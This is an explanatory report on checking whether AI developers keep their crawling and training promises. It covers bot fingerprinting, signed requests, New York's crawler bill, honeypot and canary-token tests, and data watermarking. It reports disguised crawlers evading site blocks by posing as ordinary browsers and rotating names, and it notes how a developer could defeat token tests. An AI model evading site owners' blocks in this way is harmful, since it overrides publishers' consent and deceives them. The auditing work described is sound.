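Fayolle and colleagues built nine small websites with different bot defences, or combinations of them, and one with none. Each page had a large clock, shuffled menu links and an identifier that changed with every load. They told each agent to fill in a form and report the identifier, which showed that the agent had read the live page and not a stored copy. They matched the network traffic, server log and browser fingerprint of each visit. Between 28 January and 24 February 2026 they started 1,449 visits with 12 tools, including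 six AI web agents, and obtained 1,383 usable records.

The researchers left out the simplest scrapers, then trained a classifier on 80% of the records and tested it on the rest, repeating this with ten random seeds. The classifier had to name the tool behind each visit or recognise a human. Its accuracy was 59.6% with only the IP address and network, 45.4% with only JA4, and 80.6% with both. It reached 93.1% with browser fingerprints and 99.3% with all the evidence combined. Cloud agents were easier to identify than agents on the researchers' own machines, which often had the same JA4 code as a person using Chrome on those machines.

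The researchers made the "human" visits themselves, using Chrome and Firefox on two Linux machines. A publisher therefore can't infer from the 99.3% figure how often the classifier would mistake ordinary readers for agents, since those readers use phones, Windows laptops and privacy extensions. On a site with 100,000 human visits and 500 agent visits a day, mislabelling even 0.5% of the human visits would produce 500 false reports, at least as many as the correct ones.

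Wang and colleagues had a better human sample, with 56 students who used their own computers. They ran seven agents 1,000 times each on a test site where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. Besides browser fingerprints, they recorded behaviour such as typing, scrolling and mouse movement. They scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision (the share of visits given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of visits deserving a label that get it):

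F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Identifying agents by browser fingerprint scored 0.82, and identifying them by behaviour scored 0.999. Fingerprints scored lower largely because three agents, Claude for Chrome, Browser Use and the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac, though they behaved differently. Claude normally filled a whole text field at once, and when told to type, it left less than a millisecond between keystrokes. People typed far more slowly and irregularly. Cloudflare's bot detection recognised one of the seven agents.

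| Study | AI agents | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 | Researchers on two Linux machines | 93.1% accuracy from browser fingerprints, 99.3% from all evidence |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | 56 students on their own computers | F1 of 0.82 from browser fingerprints, 0.999 from behaviour |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 | People following the agents' instructions | 100% accuracy from all evidence, F1 above 0.60 after three requests |

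Kang and colleagues' perfect score is based on 30 runs per agent. Even if all 180 runs had been independent tests, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.7%. Their result after three requests may matter more in practice, because a program that fetches only one article won't be on the site long enough for its scrolling to be measured.

The studies' findings also differ on some behaviour. Wang and colleagues saw the agent Skyvern press keys for up to the last 20 characters of an entry, while Kang and colleagues saw almost no key presses from it. Different versions or tasks could explain this, and in either case a fingerprint can go out of date. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change within four months. A classifier with a fixed set of labels will also misidentify any agent outside that set.

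The larger difficulty in checking developers' promises is that a fingerprint identifies a tool, and the tool's maker may not be the model's developer. Browser Use can run on models from several companies, and Fayolle and colleagues found that changing the model had no significant effect on the JA4 code. A site owner who recognises Browser Use still doesn't know whether an OpenAI or an Anthropic model chose the clicks, or whether either company's crawling policy covers the visit.

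### How a server checks a signed request

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets a bot's operator sign each request, so that a server can confirm the operator's identity without relying on fingerprints. An IETF working group adopted it as a standards-track document on 1 September 2026, according to Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, a proposal that builds on it. An invented request in this style looks like this:

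```
GET /archive/2026/
Host: news.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://bot.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@path"
  "signature-agent";key="sig1");
  created=1796115600;expires=1796115900;
  keyid="...";nonce="...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:...:
```

The server checks it in five steps:

1. It reads the operator's web address (bot.example) and the list of parts that the signature covers, here the site's name, the path and the operator's address.
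2. It checks that the signature is still valid, in this case for five minutes, and that it hasn't seen the nonce before. A nonce is a value for one use only, and it stops a stranger from resending a copied request.
3. It fetches the operator's public keys from a standard location on bot.example, or uses a saved copy, and picks the one that matches the key identifier.
4. It rebuilds the text that the operator should have signed, using the request as it arrived.
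5. It tests the signature against that text and the public key.

With Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, the signature consists of two values, R and S, and the last step is an equation:

S·B = R + h·A

B is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, A is the operator's public key, and h is a hash (a short numerical digest) of R, A and the rebuilt text. The operator can find an S that satisfies the equation because it knows the secret number a for which A = a·B. There is no publicly known practical way to work out a from A. If someone changes one letter of the path, h changes and the equation fails. It also fails if an intermediary innocently rewrites a covered part, so a failed check doesn't prove forgery. The computation takes little time. Chowdhury's whole exchange, which also handles permissions and payments, added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request.

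A valid signature shows that someone with bot.example's key signed the request. The site still has to know which company owns bot.example, since anyone can register a domain and sign requests. As Chowdhury points out, a signed statement of purpose proves who made it but not that it is true, and nothing in the request controls what happens to the text afterwards.

Signatures would improve the evidence in disputes such as Reddit's with Anthropic. A log line is only as trustworthy as the site owner, who could have edited the file. If the owner saves a signed request with the operator's public key, a court can verify the signature, which the owner could not have produced. The signature would prove that the request was made, but not that the site delivered the page.

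ChatGPT Agent is the documented example of an AI agent that signs its requests. Fayolle and colleagues found the two signature headers on its requests and list them as distinctive of that agent. Kang and colleagues list no non-standard headers for the ChatGPT agent they ran, so signing may depend on which OpenAI product sends the request. Wang and colleagues report that bot-detection companies have begun to support the signing standard.

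Signing can help against spoofing if a developer commits to signing every request from a named bot. An unsigned request under that name is then either a forgery or a breach of the commitment. Signing can't help a tester find traffic that a developer wants to hide, because the developer can send unsigned requests that look like ordinary browser traffic. Chowdhury acknowledges that no signing system can force a program to sign. For hidden traffic, a canary token that later appears in a chatbot's answer may be better evidence than anything in the request.

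### Whether bots should have to identify themselves

News publishers want the law to press bot operators to identify themselves. TV Tech's *New York Cracks Down on AI Bots* reports that some local news sites receive millions of bot requests a day, which add to the strain on their servers and make the traffic figures they show advertisers less believable. According to CNHI, a newspaper company, publishers claim that more than half of the traffic at some sites is not human. Digiday quotes Lindsay Van Kirk of the publisher People Inc, who has found the company's content in applications whose makers have no relationship with it. A publisher that doesn't know who collected its text can't tell whom to bill, block or sue.

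New York's legislature responded in June 2026 with the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, which the governor had not yet signed by mid-October. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, explain that crawlers visiting covered news sites would have to send an accurate User-Agent naming the software and the company behind it, and disclose every possible use of the content. The state could seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation. Publishers could also obtain subpoenas requiring internet providers to identify suspected violators, without first filing a lawsuit. The subpoenas would probably help identify crawler operators more than the naming rule would, because a dishonest operator can still send a false name, but a provider's records may connect an IP address to a customer.

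Noble (2026), in *"Stealth Crawlers" Are Not a Threat to the Open Web*, makes the opposing case on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The EFF says journalists and researchers need anonymous crawlers because sites block people who criticise them. Its examples include The Markup, a news organisation that had its crawlers identify themselves as ordinary Firefox browsers when it investigated whether Amazon favoured its own brands in search results. If Amazon had recognised the crawlers, it could have shown them different results, and an AI developer could do the same to outside testers it recognised.

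The EFF accepts that aggressive crawling harms publishers but argues that publishers should limit crawling regardless of who is behind it. The Internet Archive (2026), which preserves copies of web pages, takes a similar position. It says that anonymous AI bots strain its own servers, yet it asked the governor to veto the bill. Limits on request rates would ease the load on servers but would leave Van Kirk's question unanswered. A crawler that fetches one page a minute can copy more than 40,000 articles in a month without slowing the site, and the publisher still wouldn't know who has them.

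Martinez and colleagues note that the bill covers individuals as well as companies and has no express exemption for non-profits. It prohibits unidentified crawling of news sites only when the crawler damages or burdens the site or causes economic harm, although the EFF describes it as an outright ban. That condition would protect some researchers, though the bill gives little guidance on what counts as harm. It offers less protection against the subpoenas, since a publisher could use one to identify a crawler's operator before anyone had shown a violation.

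The EFF has a related objection to Web Bot Auth, even though signing is voluntary. If sites admit only signed bots from an approved list, they can shut out critics and competitors or charge for entry, and researchers and archivists may be unable to pay. Chowdhury's design lets sites keep public pages open to unsigned visitors and ask for signatures only on protected ones. But each site owner would decide which pages to protect, and could require signatures for all of them.

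## Honeypot pages and tokens that trace an answer to its source

A honeypot is a page or site that a tester sets up only to record who visits it and what happens to its content. If a chatbot repeats details that exist nowhere else, the page's text must have reached it somehow, even if every visitor in the server log hid its identity. The tester can therefore start from the chatbot's answer instead of having to work out who sent a request in the log. Cloudflare, Reddit and a team based mainly at Duke University have each run such a test, and each test left fewer possible routes from the page to the answer than the one before.

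### Cloudflare's new domains

Perplexity runs an "answer engine" that searches the web and uses a language model to summarise what it finds. In August 2025, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues reported complaints about Perplexity from Cloudflare customers. The customers had barred Perplexity in robots.txt and set up firewall rules against both of its declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, but it could still get their content.

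Cloudflare bought several new domains that it had not publicised and no search engine had indexed. A robots.txt file on each site barred all bots, and firewall rules blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the domains, it answered with details of their content.

After Cloudflare blocked the declared bot, its logs recorded requests from a visitor that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. The requests came from more than one network and from addresses outside Perplexity's published list. When Cloudflare blocked this visitor too, Perplexity drew on other websites and its answers lost the specific details. This change is the test's best evidence that the Chrome requests had supplied the earlier answers.

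The team ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped. When the team lifted the robots.txt ban but served it a block page, it stopped again, and no other visitor followed. This makes a general leak less likely, since content that had leaked from the domains into a shared index could also have appeared in ChatGPT's answers.

Outside the test domains, Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from Perplexity-User and 3 to 6 million from the disguised visitor, spread over tens of thousands of domains. The disguised requests therefore made up between 11% and 23% of the total. These counts are weaker evidence than the test because Cloudflare identified the disguised requests with a fingerprint built from network signals and machine learning, while in the test the visits followed questions that Cloudflare had asked.

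In a blog post that month, Perplexity disputed the totals. It argued that Cloudflare had mistaken the traffic of BrowserBase, a company that runs automated browsers for many customers, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. If that figure is right, Perplexity accounted for at most 1.5% of the disguised traffic, and Cloudflare's largest claim was badly wrong. But the reply doesn't explain the visits to the test domains. The questions about those domains had gone to Perplexity, so if BrowserBase opened the pages, it was probably doing so for Perplexity.

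Perplexity also argued that opening a page for a user isn't crawling. Its help page said that it "only crawls content in compliance with robots.txt", but Perplexity-User generally ignores the file, and every visit in the test began with a question. The robots.txt result alone may not show a broken promise, depending on the policy's wording that month. But an exemption from robots.txt would not cover switching to a browser's name after a block, because a company that publishes its bots' names and addresses leads site owners to believe they can use them to block those bots.

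Cloudflare sells bot protection, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet* (2025) discussed this interest soon afterwards. Corral and colleagues told readers that customers with an existing blocking rule were already protected from the disguised crawler, and that more than 2.5 million sites had used Cloudflare's tools to refuse AI training. They did not report how many domains or questions they tested, so readers cannot calculate a violation rate. Cloudflare's interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, which would cost little more than a few domain names. However, a later test could not directly check the original finding, because the team expected Perplexity's behaviour to change once the post was public.

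### Reddit's marked post

Cloudflare's test did not show who had carried the text from the page to Perplexity. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed in a New York federal court that October, the company created what it compared to a marked banknote: a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl and that was not accessible anywhere else on the internet. Reddit says Perplexity was answering questions with the post's contents within hours.

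If the restriction worked, the text must have passed through Google. Whether it worked depends on how Reddit enforced it. A scraper could get past a check for Googlebot's User-Agent by spoofing it, but not past a check of its address against Google's published list. Perplexity must also have retrieved the text while answering or shortly before, because an old copy could not have contained a new post and developers don't retrain a model within hours.

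The post doesn't show how the text left Google. Reddit alleges that a program copied it from Google's results pages after getting past SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping automated visitors out, and that Perplexity either did this itself or had it done. Two further pieces of evidence support that account:

- SerpApi, a company that sells tools for collecting Google results, listed Perplexity as a customer.
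- Google's records, which Reddit obtained by subpoena, show SerpApi and two other scraping companies, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, retrieving about 3.1 billion results pages with Reddit content in 13 days of July 2025.

Neither connects a particular page to Perplexity. SerpApi has many customers, and the billions of pages could have gone to any of them. Reddit itself didn't specify which defendant was responsible, blaming Perplexity "and/or its Co-Defendants".

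Perplexity's *Motion to Dismiss the First Amended Complaint* (2026) centred on that gap. It argued that the test post showed at most that Perplexity had received text someone else had taken from Google, and that the law punishes breaking through a barrier, not using text obtained that way. The motion did not dispute that the post had appeared, but this is not an admission, because a motion to dismiss tests whether the allegations would break the law if they were true.

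In January 2026, Reddit saw home internet addresses requesting far more data than people normally do, and suspected one of the defendants. Perplexity pointed out that nothing tied the traffic to any defendant. The marked post, by contrast, connects the text to Perplexity's answers, but it doesn't identify the program that fetched the text.

Even if all of Reddit's allegations are true, Perplexity may have kept its promise about robots.txt. In May 2024, after a cease-and-desist letter from Reddit, it told Reddit that it would respect the site's robots.txt and was not training models on Reddit content. Perplexity could collect Reddit posts from Google's results without visiting Reddit. Reddit's letter had demanded that Perplexity stop using its content commercially, however it obtained that content, but Perplexity reportedly promised less in its reply. The post also doesn't show whether Perplexity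 trained models on Reddit content, because an answer engine can repeat a page that no model has trained on. PPC Land's *Perplexity denies training AI models as Cloudflare documents stealth crawlers* covers both the denial and the trap, which are compatible.

At the end of July 2026, the judge allowed most of the case to continue, as MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported. The main claims rest on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the judge found it plausible that Perplexity participated directly, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity had set the search parameters and run the queries itself. He dismissed the unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims. A California court had dismissed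 Google's own claims against SerpApi over the same system, but Google had given less detail about its licences.

A ruling at this stage assumes the plaintiff's facts are true, so no court has yet examined the marked post as evidence. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases, reports that similar claims against Oxylabs also survived and that the case is proceeding without AWMProxy, which Reddit could not locate.

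### A different version of the page for every visitor

Reddit's trap could test only one route because it could be reached in only one way. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) opened a page to all visitors and gave each one a different version. Each version contained a canary token, a unique made-up detail that can be traced to the visit that supplied it if it reappears.

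The team bought 20 domains and wrote a site for each about a fictitious person or company, leaving ten blanks in the text. When a visitor arrived, a program filled the blanks with invented names, places and numbers. On a painter's site, for example, Googlebot might read that she lives in Port Ellery and studied at Harmon College. A visitor that identifies itself as Chrome and comes from a hosting company might instead read Lake Dunning and Ostrey College. If a chatbot later gives Lake Dunning and Ostrey College in an answer about her, that information came from the Chrome visit.

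Two requests counted as the same visitor if they had the same User-Agent and ASN. The sites always showed a returning visitor the same details as on its first visit. Each site recorded 592 visitors on average, and together they recorded 4,042 different visitors.

Seiden and colleagues submitted the sites to the search engines Google, Bing and Brave and waited two months. In March and April 2026 they questioned 22 chatbots about every site, using two prompts per conversation. The first prompt described the person or company without including any token, told the chatbot to search the internet, and asked one question for each blank. The second asked whether other versions of the site existed and whether they disagreed. The team hoped the first prompt would trigger a live fetch and the second would bring out text from stored copies. Where possible, they turned off chat history and training on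 conversations, which reduced the risk that a chatbot would repeat an answer from an earlier conversation.

A visitor counted as a source for a chatbot if at least two of the visitor's tokens appeared in that chatbot's answers. Four chatbots (DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid) returned nothing usable, often replying that they could find no such person or company. This table lists the other 18, some more than once.

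| Whose version of the page came back | Chatbots |
|---|---|
| The developer's own declared bot | ChatGPT, Copilot, Duck.ai, ERNIE, Gemini, Granite, Llama, Nova, Perplexity |
| Another company's search crawler | Claude, Venice and Vibe (Brave); Grok, Kimi, Perplexity, Qwen, Reka and Step-3 (Google) |
| A visitor that looked like an ordinary browser | ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka, Solar |

The matches with declared bots are a useful check on the method because the companies had already disclosed those links. Other bots are unlikely to have forged the search crawlers' names. All the tokens attributed to Googlebot had gone to Google's main network. Brave publishes no network number, but its search results showed tokens that the team had served to the network in question.

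Claude returned only text that the sites had served to Brave's crawler, and none that they had served to Anthropic's three bots (ClaudeBot, Claude-User and Claude-SearchBot). Claude's use of Brave was already public. A site owner who blocks all three bots but admits Brave's crawler may therefore still see the site's text in Claude's answers, even if none of Anthropic's bots has broken a rule.

Perplexity returned text that only Googlebot had received, as well as text served to PerplexityBot. No public document had disclosed this connection to Google. The result, which comes from sites unconnected to Reddit, supports the first part of Reddit's account, that text reaches Perplexity by way of Google. It does not show whether anyone bypassed SearchGuard.

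The six chatbots in the bottom row matter most to site owners, who can't block a visitor by name if it uses a browser's name. The strength of the evidence varies widely among them. In the first round of questions, Grok returned 129 tokens that 19 of the 20 sites had served to one Chrome identity. Two of Solar's browser identities were each supported by two tokens from one site, the minimum for a match. Kimi's answers contained text served under 21 browser names, each on a single site, including the browsers built into the WeChat messenger and the note-taking program Obsidian. The team inferred that Kimi's scraper rotates through a long list of names, possibly to avoid detection.

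### How often tokens match by chance

A chatbot that never saw the page might still guess a token correctly. Seiden and colleagues reasoned that if a detail has at least 1,000 possible values, a guess matches about once in a thousand tries, and two guesses both match about once in a million. This estimate applies only to two particular tokens belonging to one particular visitor. The team compared each answer with every visitor's tokens and accepted a match on any two of the ten, which makes a chance match more likely.

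Suppose that every answer is a random guess, that each value is equally likely, that guesses are independent, and that every blank has 4,761 possible values, the number for the smallest list in the study. Ten tokens make 45 pairs. With 592 visitors, the chance that at least one of them matches twice on one site is roughly

45 × (1/4,761)² × 592 ≈ 0.0012

or about one in 850. Questioning 18 chatbots about 20 sites makes 360 conversations, which would produce about 0.4 false matches between them.

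The team's rule is somewhat looser than this calculation assumes, because the two tokens may come from different sites. The average visitor appeared on about three sites and so held about 29 tokens, which make 406 pairs. Repeating the calculation with all 4,042 visitors and 18 chatbots gives about 1.3 false matches. The figure would be higher if some crawlers visited all 20 sites, since each of those crawlers would hold 200 tokens.

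The result also depends on the assumption that all values are equally likely. Name generators and chatbots may both favour common names. If a guess matched once in 500 times instead of once in 4,761, the chance of a false match on one site would rise from 0.12% to about 10%.

The study's results can be used to check whether chatbots guess like this at all. Under the original assumptions, each conversation should produce about 1.2 single-token coincidences (592 × 10 / 4,761), or nearly 450 in the first round. Most would involve visitors with no other match, so the team would have discarded them for falling short of two tokens, but it discarded only one. It had already thrown out all numerical tokens, which often match by accident (a chatbot may give its knowledge cutoff as 2024, for example), but names and places should still have produced a couple of hundred coincidences. Chatbots that could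 not find a site evidently didn't fill the gaps with random names from the same list, so the real number of chance matches is probably far below 1.3.

A bigger problem was that some visitors received the same token, which then no longer identified a single visit. With 592 visitors drawing from 4,761 values, a visitor has about a 12% chance of sharing a given token with another. The team discarded 207 of the 2,325 tokens in the first round (9%) for this reason. It also discarded the numerical tokens and a smaller group in which one token was part of another ("Port" in "West Port"), bringing the total to 40% of the tokens the chatbots had returned. Longer invented details, such as a six-word painting title, would avoid most of these losses.

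The test can also miss a bot whose text did reach a chatbot, and this error is harder to measure because a chatbot may read a page but leave out the details the team asked for. The absence of a bot's text from a chatbot's answers, as with GPTBot and ChatGPT, is therefore weak evidence that the text isn't in use. GPTBot collects text for training, and tracing that text requires marks designed to survive the training process.

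### Taking a site down or barring bots later

After the first round, the team took ten of the sites offline and gave the other ten a robots.txt file that barred all bots. It repeated the questions after one week and again after two, then restored the sites and asked them twice more. The table shows how many tokens the chatbots returned per site, after discards.

| State of the sites | After one week | After two weeks |
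|---|---|---|
| Offline | 46 | 28 |
| Barred by robots.txt | 74 | 65 |
| Back online | 62 | 71 |
| Ban removed | 79 | 79 |

The first round, with all 20 sites open, had produced 70. Taking sites offline cut the number by more than half within two weeks, while the ban made little difference. By Seiden and colleagues' count, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept returning content from both groups of sites. Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo's chatbot, was the only one that stopped for both groups.

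None of this shows that a crawler ignored robots.txt, because a developer can obey the ban from the first day and still answer from a copy of the page it collected the month before.

Amazon's Nova shows how hard it is to tell whether a chatbot fetches pages live or answers from stored copies. It stopped returning text when sites went offline but continued when robots.txt barred its crawler. Nova could have been fetching pages live and ignoring the ban, or answering from stored copies and deleting them when a site stopped responding. Liu and colleagues had found that Amazonbot obeyed robots.txt on both of their test sites, which favours the second explanation, though their test was more than a year older.

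The tokens cannot show which of these explanations is right because returning visitors always saw the same details. If the site gave every visitor new tokens a day after the ban took effect, any answer containing a new token would have to come from a fetch made after the crawler should have known about the ban. The server log could then show whether that visitor had read robots.txt first.

### Innocent explanations

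A chatbot can repeat text from a forbidden page even if its developer hasn't broken a promise. The three designs rule out different explanations for the repeated text.

| Explanation | Cloudflare | Reddit | Seiden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed search index | Excluded, if no search engine had the domains | Open | Identifies the search engine but not the terms |
| Old cache | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded in the first round, open after the ban |
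| Contractor | Open | Open | Identifies the visitor but not its client |
| A user's own browser | Unlikely in the test, possible in the traffic totals | Unlikely | Unlikely where matches recur across sites |

Many chatbot developers pay a search company for results, which may include text from sites that bar the chatbot's own crawler. Cloudflare's test ruled out this explanation because its domains were in no search index. Reddit deliberately let Google index its trap post, so the post could have appeared in Perplexity whether Perplexity bought the results from an authorised seller or scraped them. Reddit argues that no authorised source existed, but it needs contracts and testimony to show that. Tokens have the same limit, since Claude's arrangement with Brave and Perplexity's unexplained link to Google produce the same kind of match.

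A cached copy made before a ban plausibly explains an answer that contains text from an established site, but it is unlikely to explain one that contains text only hours old. Cloudflare and Reddit both used new material. The Duke sites were also new, but they were open to all bots for two months before the ban, so every crawler had time to make a copy it could legitimately keep. The Duke team did not test sites that barred bots from the start.

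**A contractor** hired by the developer may have fetched the page, which the developer's promises about its own bots would not cover. Perplexity in effect used this defence against Cloudflare's traffic figures, and in Reddit's case the alleged contractor is a co-defendant. A token can reveal the name and network that the contractor used, which is more than the other two designs can reveal, but the network may belong to a hosting firm with thousands of customers. The token identifies only the fetch that first took the text from the site. If a scraper copied a page and sold it on twice before a chatbot used it, the token would still point to the scraper.

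A request that looks like a person's may come from an assistant running in that person's browser. In Cloudflare's test, the disguised requests came from changing addresses on several networks, which doesn't fit one tester's laptop. This explanation can't be ruled out for the millions of requests a day, because Cloudflare did not know what had prompted each of them. No ordinary reader could open Reddit's post, although someone who knew what to search for might have seen an excerpt in Google's results. On the Duke sites, Grok returned text from 19 obscure sites that was tied to a single Chrome identity, which a reader's browser can hardly explain. The explanation is a little more plausible for Kimi, because each browser name appeared on only one site, but 21 separate readers would each have had to pass a page to the same chatbot.

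A tester could close several of these gaps by combining the designs. The tester would set up new domains that bar all bots from the first day and give each visitor a separate set of tokens, with fresh sets every day. If an answer contained one of the tokens, the tester would know which visitor had fetched the page and on what date, and could rule out an earlier lawful copy as the source. A developer could defeat the test by fetching each page under two identities and dropping any details that differed. If the visitor was an unnamed browser on a rented server, the tester would still need the hosting firm's or the developer's records to find out who had sent it.

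## Marking text to detect its use in training

Suppose a developer promises not to train on content whose owner has opted out. To check this promise, a publisher that has opted out needs evidence of what the model learned in training. Canary tokens alone don't provide it, because a chatbot may repeat a token it has just found through live search. With membership inference, the publisher looks for evidence in how the model handles text the publisher has already released. With data watermarking, the publisher adds a randomly chosen mark to its text before publication and later checks whether the model has learned the mark.

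### What membership inference measures

Membership inference usually starts from a model's loss on a text, which is the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8, its loss is 1.15. The simplest test classifies a text as training data if the loss falls below a threshold. A refinement called Min-K% Prob uses only the least likely tokens, such as the bottom fifth, since most models predict the easy ones well. The ratio test divides the loss by a second model's loss on the same text, to correct for passages that any model would predict easily.

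*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tested two published methods for detecting training texts on books that a model with 1.3 billion parameters either had or hadn't trained on. Each method's score was its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen one the model hadn't trained on, so guessing gives 0.5. The methods had scored 0.86 and 0.88 in their original evaluations, but scored 0.51 and 0.52 on these books.

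Meeus and colleagues attribute the drop to their model, which was small for its 3 trillion tokens of training data and so memorised little. The earlier scores may also have been too high. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Perturb Your Data*, point out that several benchmarks took their examples of training text from before a model's cutoff date and their examples of text the model had not seen from after it. Methods that did well on these benchmarks were mainly detecting when a text was written.

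### The missing comparison model

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that even a much better method would not provide proof, because nobody can measure its false positive rate. To measure it, a tester would have to train models in the same way as the suspect one but without the disputed article, and count how many also had a low loss on the article. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know the rest of the training data or the training procedure, and even if they did, they would have to pay to train a large model many times.

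Researchers have tried substitutes for the missing models, such as a set of articles that the publisher released after the model's training data ended. But newer articles mention newer people and events, so the model may have a lower loss on an old article only because other training text covered the same subject. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff date removes most of that difference, but then the test covers only a few weeks of articles. If the developer last copied the site a year before the cutoff, the test would find nothing even though the model had trained on thousands of older articles.

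Unpublished drafts cover the same subject at the same time as the finished article, but they differ from it in quality, and publishing the article changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia, but on none of the novels, would still have a lower loss on the published text than on the same text about Leo Osborne, because the web is full of other writing about Harry Potter. A test that compared the two versions would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the novels.

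Zhang and colleagues do accept evidence from unmarked text in one case, when a short prompt makes a model produce several sentences of an article word for word. Coincidence is a poor explanation for such a match, since so many other continuations were possible. Most owners can't use this test, because models reproduce few of their training texts exactly. The test is also less reliable for widely quoted passages, since the model may have learned them from the quotations.

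### Drawing one mark from a thousand

Random marking avoids the need for a comparison model by giving the owner something else to compare. A publisher generates 1,000 random strings, draws one by lot and puts it in the hidden code of every article. It keeps the other 999 private. When a new model comes out, the publisher measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and counts the unused ones that score at least as well as the published one, meaning that their loss is as low or lower. The p-value is

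p = (1 + number of unused marks scoring at least as well) / (number of unused marks + 1)

| Unused marks (of 999) scoring at least as well | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 7 | 0.008 |
| 49 | 0.05 |
| 499 | 0.5 |

If the model never saw the published string, it can't depend on which string the publisher drew. The published string is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. This holds for any model and any training procedure. A model may have an oddly low loss on one of the strings for some unrelated reason, but the chance that the publisher drew that string is still 1 in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if an owner accuses a developer only when the published mark ranks in the top k of N, the false positive rate is at most k/N.

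Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) built a test on the same principle in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*. They report its strength as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the loss on the published mark and the average loss on the unused ones. With 999 unused marks, the rank test can't give a p-value below 0.001, even when the z-score is −10. Getting a much smaller p-value from that z-score requires assuming that the losses follow a bell curve far out into its tail. A publisher that wants one-in-a-million evidence without that assumption has to run 999,999 unused marks through the model, though it doesn't have to publish them.

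The p-value is not the probability that the developer is innocent. If 1,000 publishers tested a developer that had kept its promise, and each would accuse it if p was 0.001 or lower, about one would accuse it wrongly.

### Keeping the draw honest

The guarantee holds only if the string is chosen at random. If an editor picks the string that looks most natural, a model may have a lower loss on it than on the others even if the model was never trained on it.

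The publisher should also seal a record of the draw before publishing anything. It can do this by depositing with a third party a hash of the full list, the chosen marks and the planned test. The hash doesn't reveal the record, but anyone can use it later to check that the record hasn't changed. Without this safeguard, the publisher could plant 20 different marks, test them all and report only the strongest result. At least one of the 20 would reach p = 0.05 about 64% of the time, even if the developer never trained on the text. The publisher could also replace the unused marks with strings that models find harder to predict.

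If the unused marks leak onto the web and the model trains on them too, the published mark no longer stands out and the test misses a violation. If someone pastes the published mark onto a site that allows training, the model may learn it there, and the publisher may accuse a developer that honoured the opt-out. Zhang and colleagues also require that the mark not affect what other people publish, which a meaningless string in a page's hidden code is unlikely to do.

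### Random strings and look-alike letters

Wei and colleagues first tested random strings on 70-million-parameter models that they trained on 100 million tokens. Adding the string to more documents made it easier to detect, but the gains were small beyond about 200 documents. Longer strings also helped, because a loss averaged over more tokens varies less from one unused string to the next. Marks were harder to detect with more training data and easier to detect in larger models. With 256 marked documents, a 410-million-parameter model's loss on the mark hardly changed as its training data grew to 12 billion tokens.

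Their other design replaces some letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". Readers see no difference, but the model receives different tokens. In the stronger version, a secret random seed determines which letters to replace in each word of the vocabulary. This version was about as easy to detect as a random string of 20 characters. It worked less well when several owners used it, because a word has only a few possible spellings and the model ended up learning most of them. Multiple owners had little effect on how well random strings worked.

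The largest model in any of these studies is BLOOM, an openly released model with 176 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues couldn't plant marks in it, so they used hashes, which look like random strings, that programmers had already posted on Stack Exchange. Most of BLOOM's training data is public, so the team could count how often each hash appeared. They compared BLOOM's loss on each hash with its loss on newly generated random strings of the same length. Detection became reliable, at a 5% false positive rate, for hashes that occurred more than about 90 times. Some of the longest hashes were detectable after only 12 occurrences, while two that occurred often gave weak results because the repeats were all in one document. For a publisher, 90 is therefore a rough guide, and spreading a mark over many pages is safer than repeating it on one.

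### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to recognise copies. Meeus and colleagues used sequences of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, mostly generated by another language model, as similar traps for detecting training use. They inserted each sequence between 1 and 1,000 times into one of 7,500 public-domain books, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the books along with the rest of its data. Because the team assigned the traps at random, a lower loss on the planted sequences can only come from training on them.

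| Trap length | AUC at 100 copies | AUC at 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.639 | 0.748 |

These results are for the ratio test, which did best at 1,000 copies. The model trained on each copy twice. Traps made of more surprising text were easier to detect, with AUCs of about 0.8.

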